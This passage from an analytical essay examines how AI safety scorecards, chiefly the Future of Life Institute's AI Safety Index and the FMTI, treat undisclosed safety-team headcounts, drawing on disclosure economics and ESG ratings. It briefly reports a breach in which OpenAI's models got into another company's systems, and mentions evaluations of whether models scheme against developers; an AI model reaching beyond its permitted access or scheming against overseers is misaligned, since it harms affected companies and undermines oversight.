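Headcount measures only inputs. A large team can spend a year on methods that fail, or on good methods that the product teams ignore. Headcount was also a poor guide to the Superalignment team's capacity, because a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources.

The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further and argues that safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does harm on balance. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models can help a company turn more general systems into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities. If so, a scorecard that rewarded larger safety teams would be rewarding the wrong thing. The argument is stronger for a method that makes a model follow instructions better, which plainly has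 commercial value, than for the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. That monitoring raises OpenAI's computing costs, and the company says it won't bill customers for it.

Grading results instead is a problem because the important ones arrive late. Safety teams at frontier companies exist partly to prevent disasters that have not yet happened, so no company has a track record of preventing them. The Hugging Face breach revealed a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards only after OpenAI's models had got into another company's systems. A scorer who had known how much OpenAI was spending on containment and monitoring in June could at least have asked whether it was enough.

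Results also depend on luck. Benton thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A company that underinvests in safety can go years without a serious incident, but its decisions about staff and chips show its priorities from the start.

This defence of measuring inputs works better for low levels of investment than for high ones. Two or three people, however talented, can't thoroughly test a frontier model, monitor its use and also do long-range alignment research. Two hundred people might do all three, but a scorer would have to look at their work to find out.

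## What developers answered when asked how many people work on safety

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their safety staff for three editions of its AI Safety Index, in summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026. Companies returned the survey 13 times but gave a number in only three of those responses. xAI supplied one, in summer 2025, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, supplied the other two.

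### The question

The question asks companies with "one or more teams focused primarily on technical AI safety research" for the full-time equivalent headcount of researchers and research engineers, and for each team's name and mission. Its examples of relevant work include mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check). When describing a team's mission, companies should distinguish immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention, from forward-looking research.

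This question comes fairly close to a workable definition of the level of safety investment, but it doesn't specify a period, so a company could report last year's average or this week's payroll. It also omits total technical staff, which is needed to calculate a share. Its instruction to count each person once, under their primary team, fits poorly with full-time equivalents, because an engineer who splits her time counts as one person if she belongs to the safety team and isn't counted if she belongs to the product team.

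Companies could also disagree about which teams to list. The question is about research teams, but companies are also asked to distinguish product safety, so they might include the people who train safety classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs).

### The answers

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 3 in one team, 1 in another | Blank | No survey returned |
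| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Declined as confidential | 20–30 across three teams | "10+" in one team |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey returned | Four areas of work, no number | Four areas of work, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey returned | No survey returned | Team names, no number |

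DeepSeek returned no survey for any of the three editions. Alibaba Cloud, which joined the index in winter 2025, and Mistral, which joined in summer 2026, did not return one either.

OpenAI's answers grew longer but no more informative about how many people work on safety. Eight subteams and projects could mean 40 people or 400. The company's 2026 response to the Future of Life Institute gave other figures that don't measure its safety staff, including a $2 million grant budget for outside research on AI and mental health. It also cited a pledge by OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus.

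In winter 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI both left the staffing question blank. Google DeepMind also left the neighbouring questions about safety practices blank, so its missing answer may have had nothing to do with staffing. xAI answered the questions immediately before and after the one on staffing, and had given a staffing number a few months earlier. In 2026, Google DeepMind answered the questions on either side but left the staffing question blank.

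Whoever assembled the table of 2026 results could also have dropped a staffing answer by mistake, although there is no sign that this happened. In the same table, OpenAI's cell for another question contains an answer about a model called "3.1 Pro", which is evidently Google DeepMind's answer about Gemini.

### Z.ai's two counts

Z.ai's reported safety headcount fell by half or more in about six months, but its two answers covered different sets of teams, so the drop is poor evidence of staff cuts. The 20–30 people it reported to the Future of Life Institute in winter 2025 belonged to an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. Post-training includes a lot of work that makes a model more useful rather than safer, and Z.ai preferred not to describe the teams' missions. The 2026 answer covers a single team, the Safety Center, so the count may no longer include evaluators and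 post-training staff.

"10+" is a minimum, so Z.ai could have given the same answer with 25 people in the Safety Center. The two responses are compatible with a shrinking, stable, or growing team.

The 2026 answer is probably the better guide to how many people work mainly on safety. But all the work Z.ai lists for the Safety Center is immediate product safety, so the company could have no one doing forward-looking research.

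Another reason to be cautious about Z.ai's answers is that in both 2025 surveys it described its safety framework as "Published & Implementation in progress", but the institute found no published framework either time. In 2026, Z.ai changed its answer to say that it hadn't published one. An outsider could check whether a framework had been published by looking for the document, which isn't possible with a headcount.

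### Why companies that gave no number came first

Anthropic and OpenAI have never said how many people they have working on safety, yet they ranked first and second in all three editions of the index. In summer 2026 they scored 2.66 and 2.28 out of 4.3, while Z.ai scored 0.88. These rankings would be very unlikely if the index gave much weight to headcount and treated an undisclosed headcount as zero.

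None of the index's 37 indicators is a count of safety staff. In 2026 the panel received the staffing answers as part of the evidence on company culture, one of 13 rows in the sheet on safety frameworks. The same row covered channels for reporting concerns and protection from retaliation. Reviewers could decide how much weight to give the staffing answers.

Reviewers had other evidence of effort at the leading companies, mainly published research. The Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, includes an indicator for technical safety research. The Future of Life Institute takes its list of papers from AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by Zach Stein-Perlman, and adds newer papers and work by companies the tracker omits. Reviewers in 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the institute,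 the three scored above the rest in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers.

Published evaluations are further evidence of effort. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models could carry out AI research autonomously or scheme against their developers, and two reviewers said OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. Because this work takes staff, a reader of a long system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) can infer that more than three people worked on the tests, even if the card doesn't give the number.

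The Future of Life Institute made this kind of inference openly in winter 2025, when it listed "substantial investment in technical safety research" among the reasons for Anthropic's lead, although Anthropic had not disclosed how much it invested. The institute reported that xAI and Meta "have not presented evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research". xAI had given a figure of four people earlier in the year, which would fit that description.

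Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how many people work on safety, but they did disclose other information about their safety work. Their high grades still depend on disclosure, because reviewers could not have credited research and test results that a company kept secret. But a large body of published research is much harder to fake than a headcount. Judging companies by their published research also gets the broad order right here, if the previous section's rough outside estimate of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI is correct. That estimate is far above any count Z.ai has given, and OpenAI ranks far above Z.ai.

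The method is much weaker for comparing companies of similar standing. In winter 2025, Anthropic scored 1.22 on Existential Safety, Google DeepMind 1.15 and OpenAI 1.00. These scores don't justify concluding that Anthropic had the largest safety team and OpenAI the smallest.

### xAI's four people

xAI's response in summer 2025 is the most detailed staffing answer in the three surveys. A team called AI Safety Engineer had three people, who did forward-looking research and also worked on jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. A Product Safety team had one person. The later outside estimate of two or three safety staff at xAI is close to this count, which makes both figures more believable.

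The panel's reaction to the number is hard to find. In its published recommendations, the Future of Life Institute told xAI to do more risk assessment, strengthen its draft safety framework and publish a whistleblowing policy, but didn't mention the size of xAI's team. In the same list, the institute told OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity" and Meta to significantly increase its investment in technical safety research.

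It is odd that the institute urged OpenAI to rebuild its safety team but didn't urge xAI to build one. OpenAI had given no number, but its team was very probably many times larger than xAI's, even after the departures of 2024. Perhaps the publicity around those departures made OpenAI's losses more noticeable than the small size of xAI's team. The institute may also have left out hiring at xAI because it presented its recommendations as examples of ways to improve with "relatively modest effort", though rebuilding OpenAI's team is hardly a modest effort either. The omission doesn't show that reviewers thought four people were enough.

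xAI received no public criticism of its safety team's size in the edition where it disclosed having four people. A year later, when xAI had stopped returning the survey, the institute advised it to build a substantial safety team. The change may reflect events at xAI, changes in the panel or the missing survey, and the institute doesn't distinguish between these explanations in its summary.

xAI's grades don't isolate the effect of the number. It got an F for Existential Safety in summer 2025, the domain where a tiny research team should matter most. But OpenAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F there as well.

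### The closest match to Labs A and B

The closest real parallel to the invented labs also came in summer 2025. xAI disclosed that it had four safety staff, while Zhipu said the information was confidential. xAI scored 1.23 points overall and Zhipu scored 0.62. A few months later, Zhipu reported 20–30 people. If Zhipu already had about that many in the summer, xAI outscored a company with a larger safety team that hadn't disclosed its size.

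This would count as an inversion only if xAI's greater openness caused its higher score. Openness probably did help xAI, but mostly openness about matters other than staffing. The two widest gaps between the companies were in Information Sharing, where xAI got a C+ and Zhipu a D, and in Safety Frameworks, where xAI got a D+ for a draft framework and Zhipu got an F because it had not published the framework it promised. Nothing in the published results suggests that xAI's staffing answer of "three" and "one" raised its score much.

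The assumption about Zhipu's team is also doubtful because the figure of 20–30 included post-training staff. A count of safety specialists alone might have been much closer to xAI's four.

The same comparison in winter 2025 gives the opposite result on disclosure. Z.ai reported how many people work on safety and xAI left the question blank, yet xAI scored 1.50 for Safety Frameworks and Z.ai scored 0.88. A published framework evidently counted for more in that domain than a disclosed safety team, which is reasonable because the domain is supposed to assess frameworks.

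### Credit for having a team

Reviewers gave some credit for safety teams in the Safety Frameworks domain. The grades for that domain are below, with numerical scores for the one edition where the Future of Life Institute reported them by domain alongside its findings.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
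| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ (1.50) | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F (0.55) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F (0.55) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

In winter 2025, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework, but Z.ai scored 0.33 points more than the other two. The institute reports that reviewers acknowledged Z.ai's investment in its safety team and a commitment to disclose "system prompts" to regulators if a model proved unacceptably risky. The second item looks like a misreading, because the survey option Z.ai chose was about "prompt disclosure" to a regulator, where "prompt" means quick. Both items came from Z.ai's survey response, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had returned the survey.

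Z.ai's staffing answer may have helped raise its grade from an F to a D-. In the summer, when the company (also known as Zhipu) got the F, it reported the same policy on notifying regulators but kept its staff numbers confidential. However, two new reviewers also joined the panel between the two editions, and the institute began giving reviewers background on Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 over the same period, a bigger increase than Z.ai's, even though DeepSeek had disclosed no staff numbers.

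The link is more explicit in summer 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all lacked a published framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The Future of Life Institute writes that Z.ai and Alibaba "received a small raise in the grade due to dedicated safety teams".

Alibaba and DeepSeek make the cleanest comparison. Neither returned the survey, and both had signed the same Chinese safety commitments, which include setting up specialised teams for AI risk assessment and safety. Signing therefore can't explain why only Alibaba got the raise.

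The survey can't explain it either. In this domain's evidence sheet, one row describes other companies' safety teams, but Alibaba's entry is "Not applicable", as are DeepSeek's and Mistral's. Elsewhere in its report, the institute says Alibaba has a "two-layered safety strategy" involving a team that works on its Qwen models and the company's security team, but gives no headcount for either. Reviewers may have used evidence from another domain or what they already knew about the company.

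The raise therefore seems to have been for having an identifiable team, whatever its size. Alibaba got it without giving a number, and Z.ai got it with a lower number than it had given before. Z.ai's grade was a D- both when it reported 20–30 people and when it reported "10+".

This kind of credit can still produce an inversion, because DeepSeek would get no credit for a safety team that outsiders haven't identified. But showing that an inversion happened would require knowing how many people work on safety at DeepSeek or Mistral, and the surveys contain no figure for either company.

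An outsider also can't tell how large the raise was. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, lets reviewers weigh the evidence as they choose, and doesn't have every reviewer grade every domain. Its sentence about the raise could describe one reviewer's comment or a view most of them shared. The difference between an F and a D- can also be tiny, because a score of 0.69 is an F and 0.70 is a D-.

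The winter 2025 scores give a rough upper limit on the effect in that edition. If Z.ai's whole 0.33-point advantage over DeepSeek and Alibaba in Safety Frameworks came from its staffing answer, the answer added about 0.055 points to its overall score, which is the average of six domains. Z.ai finished fifth with 1.12, just ahead of Meta with 1.10. Without those 0.055 points, it would have had about 1.06 and finished sixth.

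Meta did not return the survey that time. Given its size, it plausibly had more safety staff than Z.ai, though none of its answers confirms this. If so, disclosure may have put Z.ai one place above Meta despite its smaller safety team.

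## What silence about safety resources tells an outsider

A sceptical reader would reply that if Meta had a larger safety team than Z.ai, it would have reported the number. Economists call the formal version of this argument *unravelling*. If a company could prove a fact about itself at no cost and doesn't, outsiders should conclude that the fact is unflattering. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* each presented a version in 1981. Both papers are about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality, but the same reasoning applies to a lab that knows the size of its own safety team.

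### How unravelling works

Suppose five labs of the same size build similar models and have 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 safety researchers. Readers know these five numbers but not which lab has which. If every lab keeps quiet, their best guess for each is the average, 60. The lab with 100 can then improve its reputation by publishing its number. Once it does, the average of the other four falls to 50, which gives the lab with 80 a reason to publish too.

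| Labs still silent | What readers assume about each | Largest silent team | Its gain from publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The lab with 20 gains nothing by publishing and may stay silent, but by then readers already know its number. The labs don't have to take turns. Managers who can work through the table to its last row will publish immediately.

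The argument also applies to vague answers. A suspicious reader should assume the least flattering figure that fits what a company said, because a company with 25 people could have written "25", or at least "20+". That reader should therefore take Z.ai's "10+" as 10.

This has not worked for the AI developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which have done roughly the opposite. xAI published a count of four safety researchers, while OpenAI, with about 200 by an outside estimate, has never given a number. If it had worked, Lab B would disclose its 120 safety researchers, and only labs like C, which has three, would stay silent. Scoring silence as zero would then be nearly right.

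Unravelling depends on five premises: publishing costs nothing, outsiders can check what a company publishes, the company knows its own figure, everybody thinks a higher figure is better, and readers are suspicious of silence. For safety staffing, all five are doubtful to varying degrees.

### Why a well-staffed lab might stay quiet

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyses disclosure when publishing has a cost. Suppose that in the five-lab example, publishing hurts a lab as much as having readers think it has 25 fewer safety researchers. The labs with 100 and 80 still publish, because they gain 40 and 30. The lab with 60 would gain only 20, so it stays silent, and unravelling stops there. Readers assume 40 for each of the three silent labs, though one has 20 and another has 60. Silence is no longer clearly bad news, because a silent lab may have a decent number that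 isn't high enough to be worth publishing.

Counting safety staff is easy, so any reason to withhold the number would have to come from what happens after a lab publishes it. Zhipu called its number confidential, but it's hard to see what a competitor could do with it. How a lab divides its computing power is more sensitive. A lab is more likely to worry about how next year's figure will compare. A company that reports 200 safety researchers one year and 150 the next has to explain the drop, and one whose team stays at 200 while the rest of the company doubles has to explain why the team's share of staff fell.

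Even a small disadvantage to publishing can stop unravelling if the reward is also small, and the reward for disclosing safety staffing seems tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic topped the AI Safety Index without giving a number, and Z.ai's answer in winter 2025 was worth at most about 0.055 points overall. If the five labs' readers cared half as much about headcount, the same disadvantage would be equivalent to 50 researchers instead of 25. That is more than even the best-staffed lab could gain by publishing, so no lab would publish.

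The premise that outsiders can check the figure is only partly true. An outright lie is risky, because any employee could expose it. But a company can stretch the definition of safety work without lying. Z.ai's figure of 20–30 people, which included a post-training team, may be an example. A lab with 60 full-time alignment researchers might prefer to report nothing rather than appear in a table beside a rival that reports 150 by counting content moderators. Readers who expect such stretching will also discount honest figures, which gives labs less reason to publish them.

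In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that a company has the information. A company without it stays silent, and one with a bad figure can stay silent too, because outsiders can't tell the two apart.

Imagine 100 labs, with 20 at each of the five team sizes. One lab in five has never counted its safety staff. Those 20 labs are silent and average 60 safety researchers. Among the 80 labs that have counted, the 32 with teams of 20 or 40 also stay silent, and they average 30. In total, 52 labs are silent, with an average of about 42 safety researchers. A lab with 40 therefore does slightly better by staying silent than by publishing, while a lab with 60 does better by publishing.

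Dye's excuse for silence, that a manager may not know the number, is weak for headcount, because the manager could probably get it in an afternoon. It is stronger for compute, which teams may share and managers may reallocate every few months.

Outsiders also can't tell whether anybody at the company considered the question. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral returned no survey in 2026, perhaps because nobody there wanted to spend time on 35 questions from an American nonprofit. A missing survey is much weaker evidence about staffing than a single blank in a completed form, like Google DeepMind's in 2026.

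Not everyone agrees that a higher safety headcount is better. An investor might see a large safety team as an expense, and a critic who thinks safety research helps companies build more dangerous models would see it as a bad sign. The same number can also look high as a headcount and low as a share of staff. If OpenAI published a figure of 200, some journalists would report that it has the largest known safety team at any lab, and others would report that more than 95% of the company works on something else. A company that expects the second headline has a reason to withhold the number, even if it would rank first by headcount.

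Silence should count for more when these excuses don't apply. xAI is the best example, because it gave a number in summer 2025 and left the question blank a few months later. If its team had grown from four to 40, xAI would have had good news that was easy to report. The blank doesn't prove that the team stayed small, since a different employee may have filled in the form, but it is better evidence of that than the silence of Anthropic, which has been silent all along.

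### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Unravelling also fails if readers give silent companies the benefit of the doubt. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

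This design satisfies the other four premises. Revealing the number was free, the receiver could trust a revealed number, the sender always knew the number, and every sender wanted the receiver to guess high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

In practice, Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, but unravelling was incomplete because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders expected this. How much they withheld depended closely on what they thought receivers would guess, and those predictions were right on average.

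The process stalls because receivers guess too high when senders stay silent. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so the hidden numbers average 1.5, but receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing. A sender with a 2 then earns more by staying silent than by telling the truth, and will start revealing the number only when receivers lower their guess below 2.

Receivers in the experiment lacked suspicion when they did not get repeated feedback, and scorecard readers get hardly any. A receiver who keeps guessing too high can learn from seeing the true number. Someone who assumes that Anthropic has 150 safety researchers still doesn't know whether that is right after three editions of the AI Safety Index. Journalists and policymakers may be warier than participants in an experiment, but they have had little chance to learn how wary they should be.

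A column on voluntary disclosure on VoxEU, an economics policy site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A scorecard that enters a zero for silence does this crudely, by assuming the worst about every company that doesn't publish. This is reasonable when companies could easily publish and would clearly benefit from a good figure. But well-staffed companies have other reasons to keep quiet about safety staffing, so a zero can make readers who were too trusting too suspicious.

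### Four ways to score a blank

Scorers have alternatives to giving zero for an unpublished figure, and the three invented labs show how each alternative affects the scores. Lab A publishes its share of safety researchers, which is 2%, while B (6%) and C (0.75%) don't publish theirs. As before, a lab earns 1 point for every 2 percentage points, up to 5 points, but now it gets no credit for publishing. The scorecard also has a second item, the quality of safety testing, on which all three labs get 3 out of 5. A lab's final score is the average of the two items.

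| How scorers treat an undisclosed share | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As zero | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| As missing, left out of the average | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| As the average of similar companies (3%) | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| As a range from lowest to highest possible | 2 | 1.5–4 | 1.5–4 |
| True shares, if scorers knew them | 2 | 3 | 1.69 |

The correct order is B, A, C. None of the four treatments produces it, because all of them give B and C the same score.

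Scoring silence as zero favours A, the only lab that publishes. It is also the only treatment under which every lab does better by publishing, so it should suit scorers who mainly want more information. B would rise from 1.5 to 3 and C from 1.5 to 1.69. Until B publishes, however, readers see the best-staffed lab tied for last. Labs also have an incentive to relabel a few engineers as safety staff, because any number above zero raises their score.

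If scorers leave the missing item out, they judge the silent labs on testing alone, and both beat A. A could raise its score from 2 to 3 by withdrawing its figure. Any lab whose safety share would score worse than the rest of its record has the same incentive to withhold it. C benefits most, since it gets 3 instead of the 1.69 it deserves. B gets the right score, but only because its staffing and testing would both earn 3 points.

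If a scorecard estimates a silent lab's share from similar companies, labs above the average gain by publishing and labs below it gain by keeping quiet. Suppose that companies comparable to B and C publish shares averaging 3%. C then gets credit for four times its real share, and B for half of its real share. A is also below the average and would get 2.25 if it stopped publishing.

That is how unravelling starts, but the scorer's estimate for silent labs can also stop it. In the unravelling argument, readers lower their guess about the silent labs each time a good lab publishes. A scorer who averages the published figures may raise it instead. In the five-lab example, once the labs with 100 and 80 researchers have published, this scorer would assign 90 to each of the other three, whose true average is 40. An estimate based on published figures therefore needs a deduction for silence, and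 nobody knows how large it should be.

A range avoids false precision, but it doesn't let the scorer rank B or C against A, because each could have any share from 0% to 100% and so score anywhere from 1.5 to 4. Readers may also be tempted to take the midpoint, 2.75, which puts both silent labs ahead of A.

Other evidence can make the range useful. Suppose an outsider finds 70 people at Lab B whose papers and profiles show that they work on safety. B's share is then at least 3.5% and its score at least 2.4, so B is definitely ahead of A even though B has not disclosed its share. A similar search at Lab C might find only two people, which would leave its range almost as wide. Using this evidence favours labs whose staff publish under their own names, and it gives other labs a reason to allow that. In this example, it is also the only way of treating silence that gives B and C different results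 while both stay silent.

### What happened when a ratings company switched to zero

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings providers have had to deal with undisclosed data for much longer than AI scorecards have. Refinitiv, a leading provider, gave companies half the maximum score for data they had not disclosed until April 2020, when it switched to zero.

The switch changed the ratings a lot, although the companies were behaving the same as before. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, compared scores they had downloaded before and after the switch and found that 86% of firms lost points. Scores fell by an average of 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and some moved by as much as 25. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that the median environmental score fell by 44%, compared with 7% for governance. Only 70%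 of the entries in the top tenth were the same under both versions. Refinitiv also changed how it weighted its measures for different industries, so the missing-data rule may not account for all of the difference. But Kiesel and Schnitzler say that Refinitiv's other changes don't explain why most firms lost points.

Lenders seem to have taken the new scores seriously. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite a study that found interest margins on affected firms' loans rose by about 10% relative to firms whose scores hadn't changed.

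According to Kiesel and Schnitzler, Refinitiv wanted to encourage firms to disclose more, and they did. Among firms that lost more than 10 points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% before the switch to more than 80% two years later, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. But these firms had begun to disclose more before April 2020, so Kiesel and Schnitzler don't conclude that the zeros caused the increase.

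The same switch tended to raise the scores of firms with high carbon emissions. These firms probably already reported in detail, because investors and regulators had been asking them about emissions for years, so they moved up when Refinitiv marked down firms that reported less. This comes uncomfortably close to an inversion, although Kiesel and Schnitzler also found that the firms whose scores rose later reduced their carbon emissions relative to their size.

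Scoring missing data as zero also favours large companies, which can afford a department to supply the data. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel showed in 2020 that larger companies got better scores in ASSET4, the database that became Refinitiv's, and asked whether the ratings favoured firms with more resources for producing data. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) repeated the analysis on the newer database in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and found that the bias remained, although Refinitiv said it had minimized it. The asset manager Mirova, summarizing their work in *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, reports that the bias has grown since 2019.

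Larger firms might simply behave better, and the bias existed before the 2020 switch, so zeros for unreported data can't be its only cause. *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics* (Funken, 2022) gives the most direct evidence that they contribute to it. Funken analysed almost 84,000 yearly records from up to 11,792 firms and concluded that penalizing unreported data adds to large firms' existing advantage. By his estimate, severe size and transparency biases affect at least 75.1% of Refinitiv's yearly scores. After he corrected for the part of the bias that came from the scoring method, the scores better predicted which firms would appear in the news for controversial conduct. Removing the penalty for silence should have made the scores worse at this if silence were a reliable sign of bad conduct.

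Still, silence may well contain some information, even if scoring it as zero is a bad way to use it. *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar* proposes recording missing information as a separate part of the score, and finds that this strengthens the relationship between Refinitiv's scores and companies' risk.

The size bias probably matters less for a single question about safety staff than for ESG ratings, which can use up to 186 measures per company. Z.ai has answered the staffing question twice, while Google DeepMind has never answered it, despite having Google's resources behind it. The bias matters more for a long scorecard like the FMTI, where a company has to document 100 separate items.

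### When nobody has reported an incident

Scoring a missing figure as zero can also make a company look better than it is. If an indicator counts something bad, such as cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, a company that doesn't report a figure gets a perfect record.

When reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index graded governance and accountability, they had little evidence about how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat employees who raise concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any whistleblower or retaliation incidents at these companies. The institute thinks such a record doesn't demonstrate robust accountability, but doesn't usually document a failure either.

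A clean record is stronger evidence of good conduct when outsiders would be more likely to hear about a problem. Suppose a company that mistreats whistleblowers has a 30% chance of ending up in the news for it, and a company that treats them well has a 5% chance, because some accusations are unfair. A reader who starts at even odds and sees no stories should then be about 58% confident that the company treats whistleblowers well. If the chances are only 3% and 1%, the reader should be only about 51% confident.

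The lower figures are probably closer to the truth for DeepSeek and Z.ai. Neither has published a whistleblowing policy, and an employee's complaint in Beijing or Hangzhou is less likely to reach an English-speaking reviewer than one in San Francisco. Reviewers were therefore right to give the clean records little weight, as the grades suggest they did. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance and accountability. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. OpenAI, which has published its whistleblowing policy, got a C, although reviewers found its track record inconsistent with that policy.

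## Whether openness deserves credit of its own

OpenAI arguably deserves credit for publishing its whistleblowing policy, even if its record falls short of that policy. An employee or a journalist can compare an incident at OpenAI with the written policy and point to what the company got wrong. Nobody can do that with DeepSeek, which hasn't published a whistleblowing policy.

People who favour disclosure credit can argue the same way about safety staffing. Outsiders can check a developer's staffing figure and compare it with next year's only if the developer publishes it. If scorers punish a developer for an embarrassing figure, it will stop publishing. On this argument, a scorecard should give some points for publishing the figure, even if it is low.

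### What readers gain from seeing the number

When Lab A discloses that 8 of its 400 technical staff work on safety, its customers and regulators can ask whether eight are enough. Bommasani and colleagues expect the FMTI to work in roughly this way. It draws attention to what companies disclose, which helps the press, investors and customers apply pressure, and it helps employees who want more openness argue for it internally.

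This only helps if somebody reacts, and the Future of Life Institute's published recommendations didn't mention xAI's four safety staff.

A developer can also collect the credit without spending anything on safety. Companies seem to go for the points that take the least work. One person can describe a risk in an afternoon, but testing for it takes researchers and computing time. Bommasani and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 developers in the 2024 FMTI described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias, and only four earned the point for evaluating intentional ones, such as disinformation.

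Publishing takes work of its own. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing a fact, and Bommasani and colleagues came to see this coordination as a key barrier to disclosure. A scorecard can fairly credit companies for that work, but the work doesn't make their models any safer.

### Whether anyone can check it

Outsiders can easily check some published figures without access to a lab's computers. In 2024 Writer reported that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours in total. Multiplying the chips by the days gives about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. Writer also reported using 812 megawatt-hours of energy, which works out at about 450 watts per chip on the larger count and 890 on the smaller. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 400 watts, so the 910,000 figure is probably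 the mistake.

The check works because Writer published several figures that must be consistent with each other. A safety headcount published alone has no other figure to be checked against, so a lab could easily announce a false one. If Lab B also published its total technical staff, the name and job of each team, and its rule for counting people who split their time, outsiders could compare the headcount with the names on the lab's papers and with professional profiles.

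Comparing one year with the next requires the same detail, as Z.ai's two counts of different teams show. The argument from checking therefore supports crediting a figure that comes with its definition much more strongly than it supports crediting any figure.

### Whether punishment drives figures away

Disclosure can hurt a company's reputation. *Sustainability reporting and perceptions of corporate reputation* (Lee Brown, Guidry and Patten, 2009) studied companies that issued their first separate sustainability report between 2001 and 2007. Their reputation scores didn't change significantly on average, but scores fell in socially exposed industries. Frontier AI is surely such an industry, so a developer has some reason to worry about how the public will react when it first publishes its safety headcount.

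A scorecard may not be able to remove the worry by promising not to punish anyone. The FMTI already gives the same point for large and small numbers, yet companies have stopped publishing figures.

AI21 Labs is the best example. In 2024 it disclosed that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted 200–300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A year later the index scored a newer AI21 model, Jamba 1.6, and the company gave none of the three figures. It wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon offset programmes.

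AI21 rents its chips, so it may have lacked good energy data for Jamba, though it had estimated energy use the year before. It could have worked out how much computing the training took without a provider's help. No scorer had marked it down for the 2024 figures, and new ones would have been worth up to three points, but AI21 didn't publish any and finished third.

A figure that earns a company a point from researchers at Stanford may still annoy a customer or help a competitor. Credit for disclosure only works if it outweighs those drawbacks. A few points out of 100 did not outweigh AI21's reason for withholding information, whatever it was.

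### Three years of FMTI scores

When the index launched in 2023, its lead researcher, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparing companies would motivate them to become more transparent. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Each edition scored a different set of companies, so the table also shows the scores of those that appeared in all three.

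| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies scored (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| The six scored every time | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing more. The 100 indicators stayed the same, and Bommasani and colleagues calculate that companies' reports disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which was worth 14.2 points, or about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could come from new companies and models, or from facts that the researchers' search had missed the first time.

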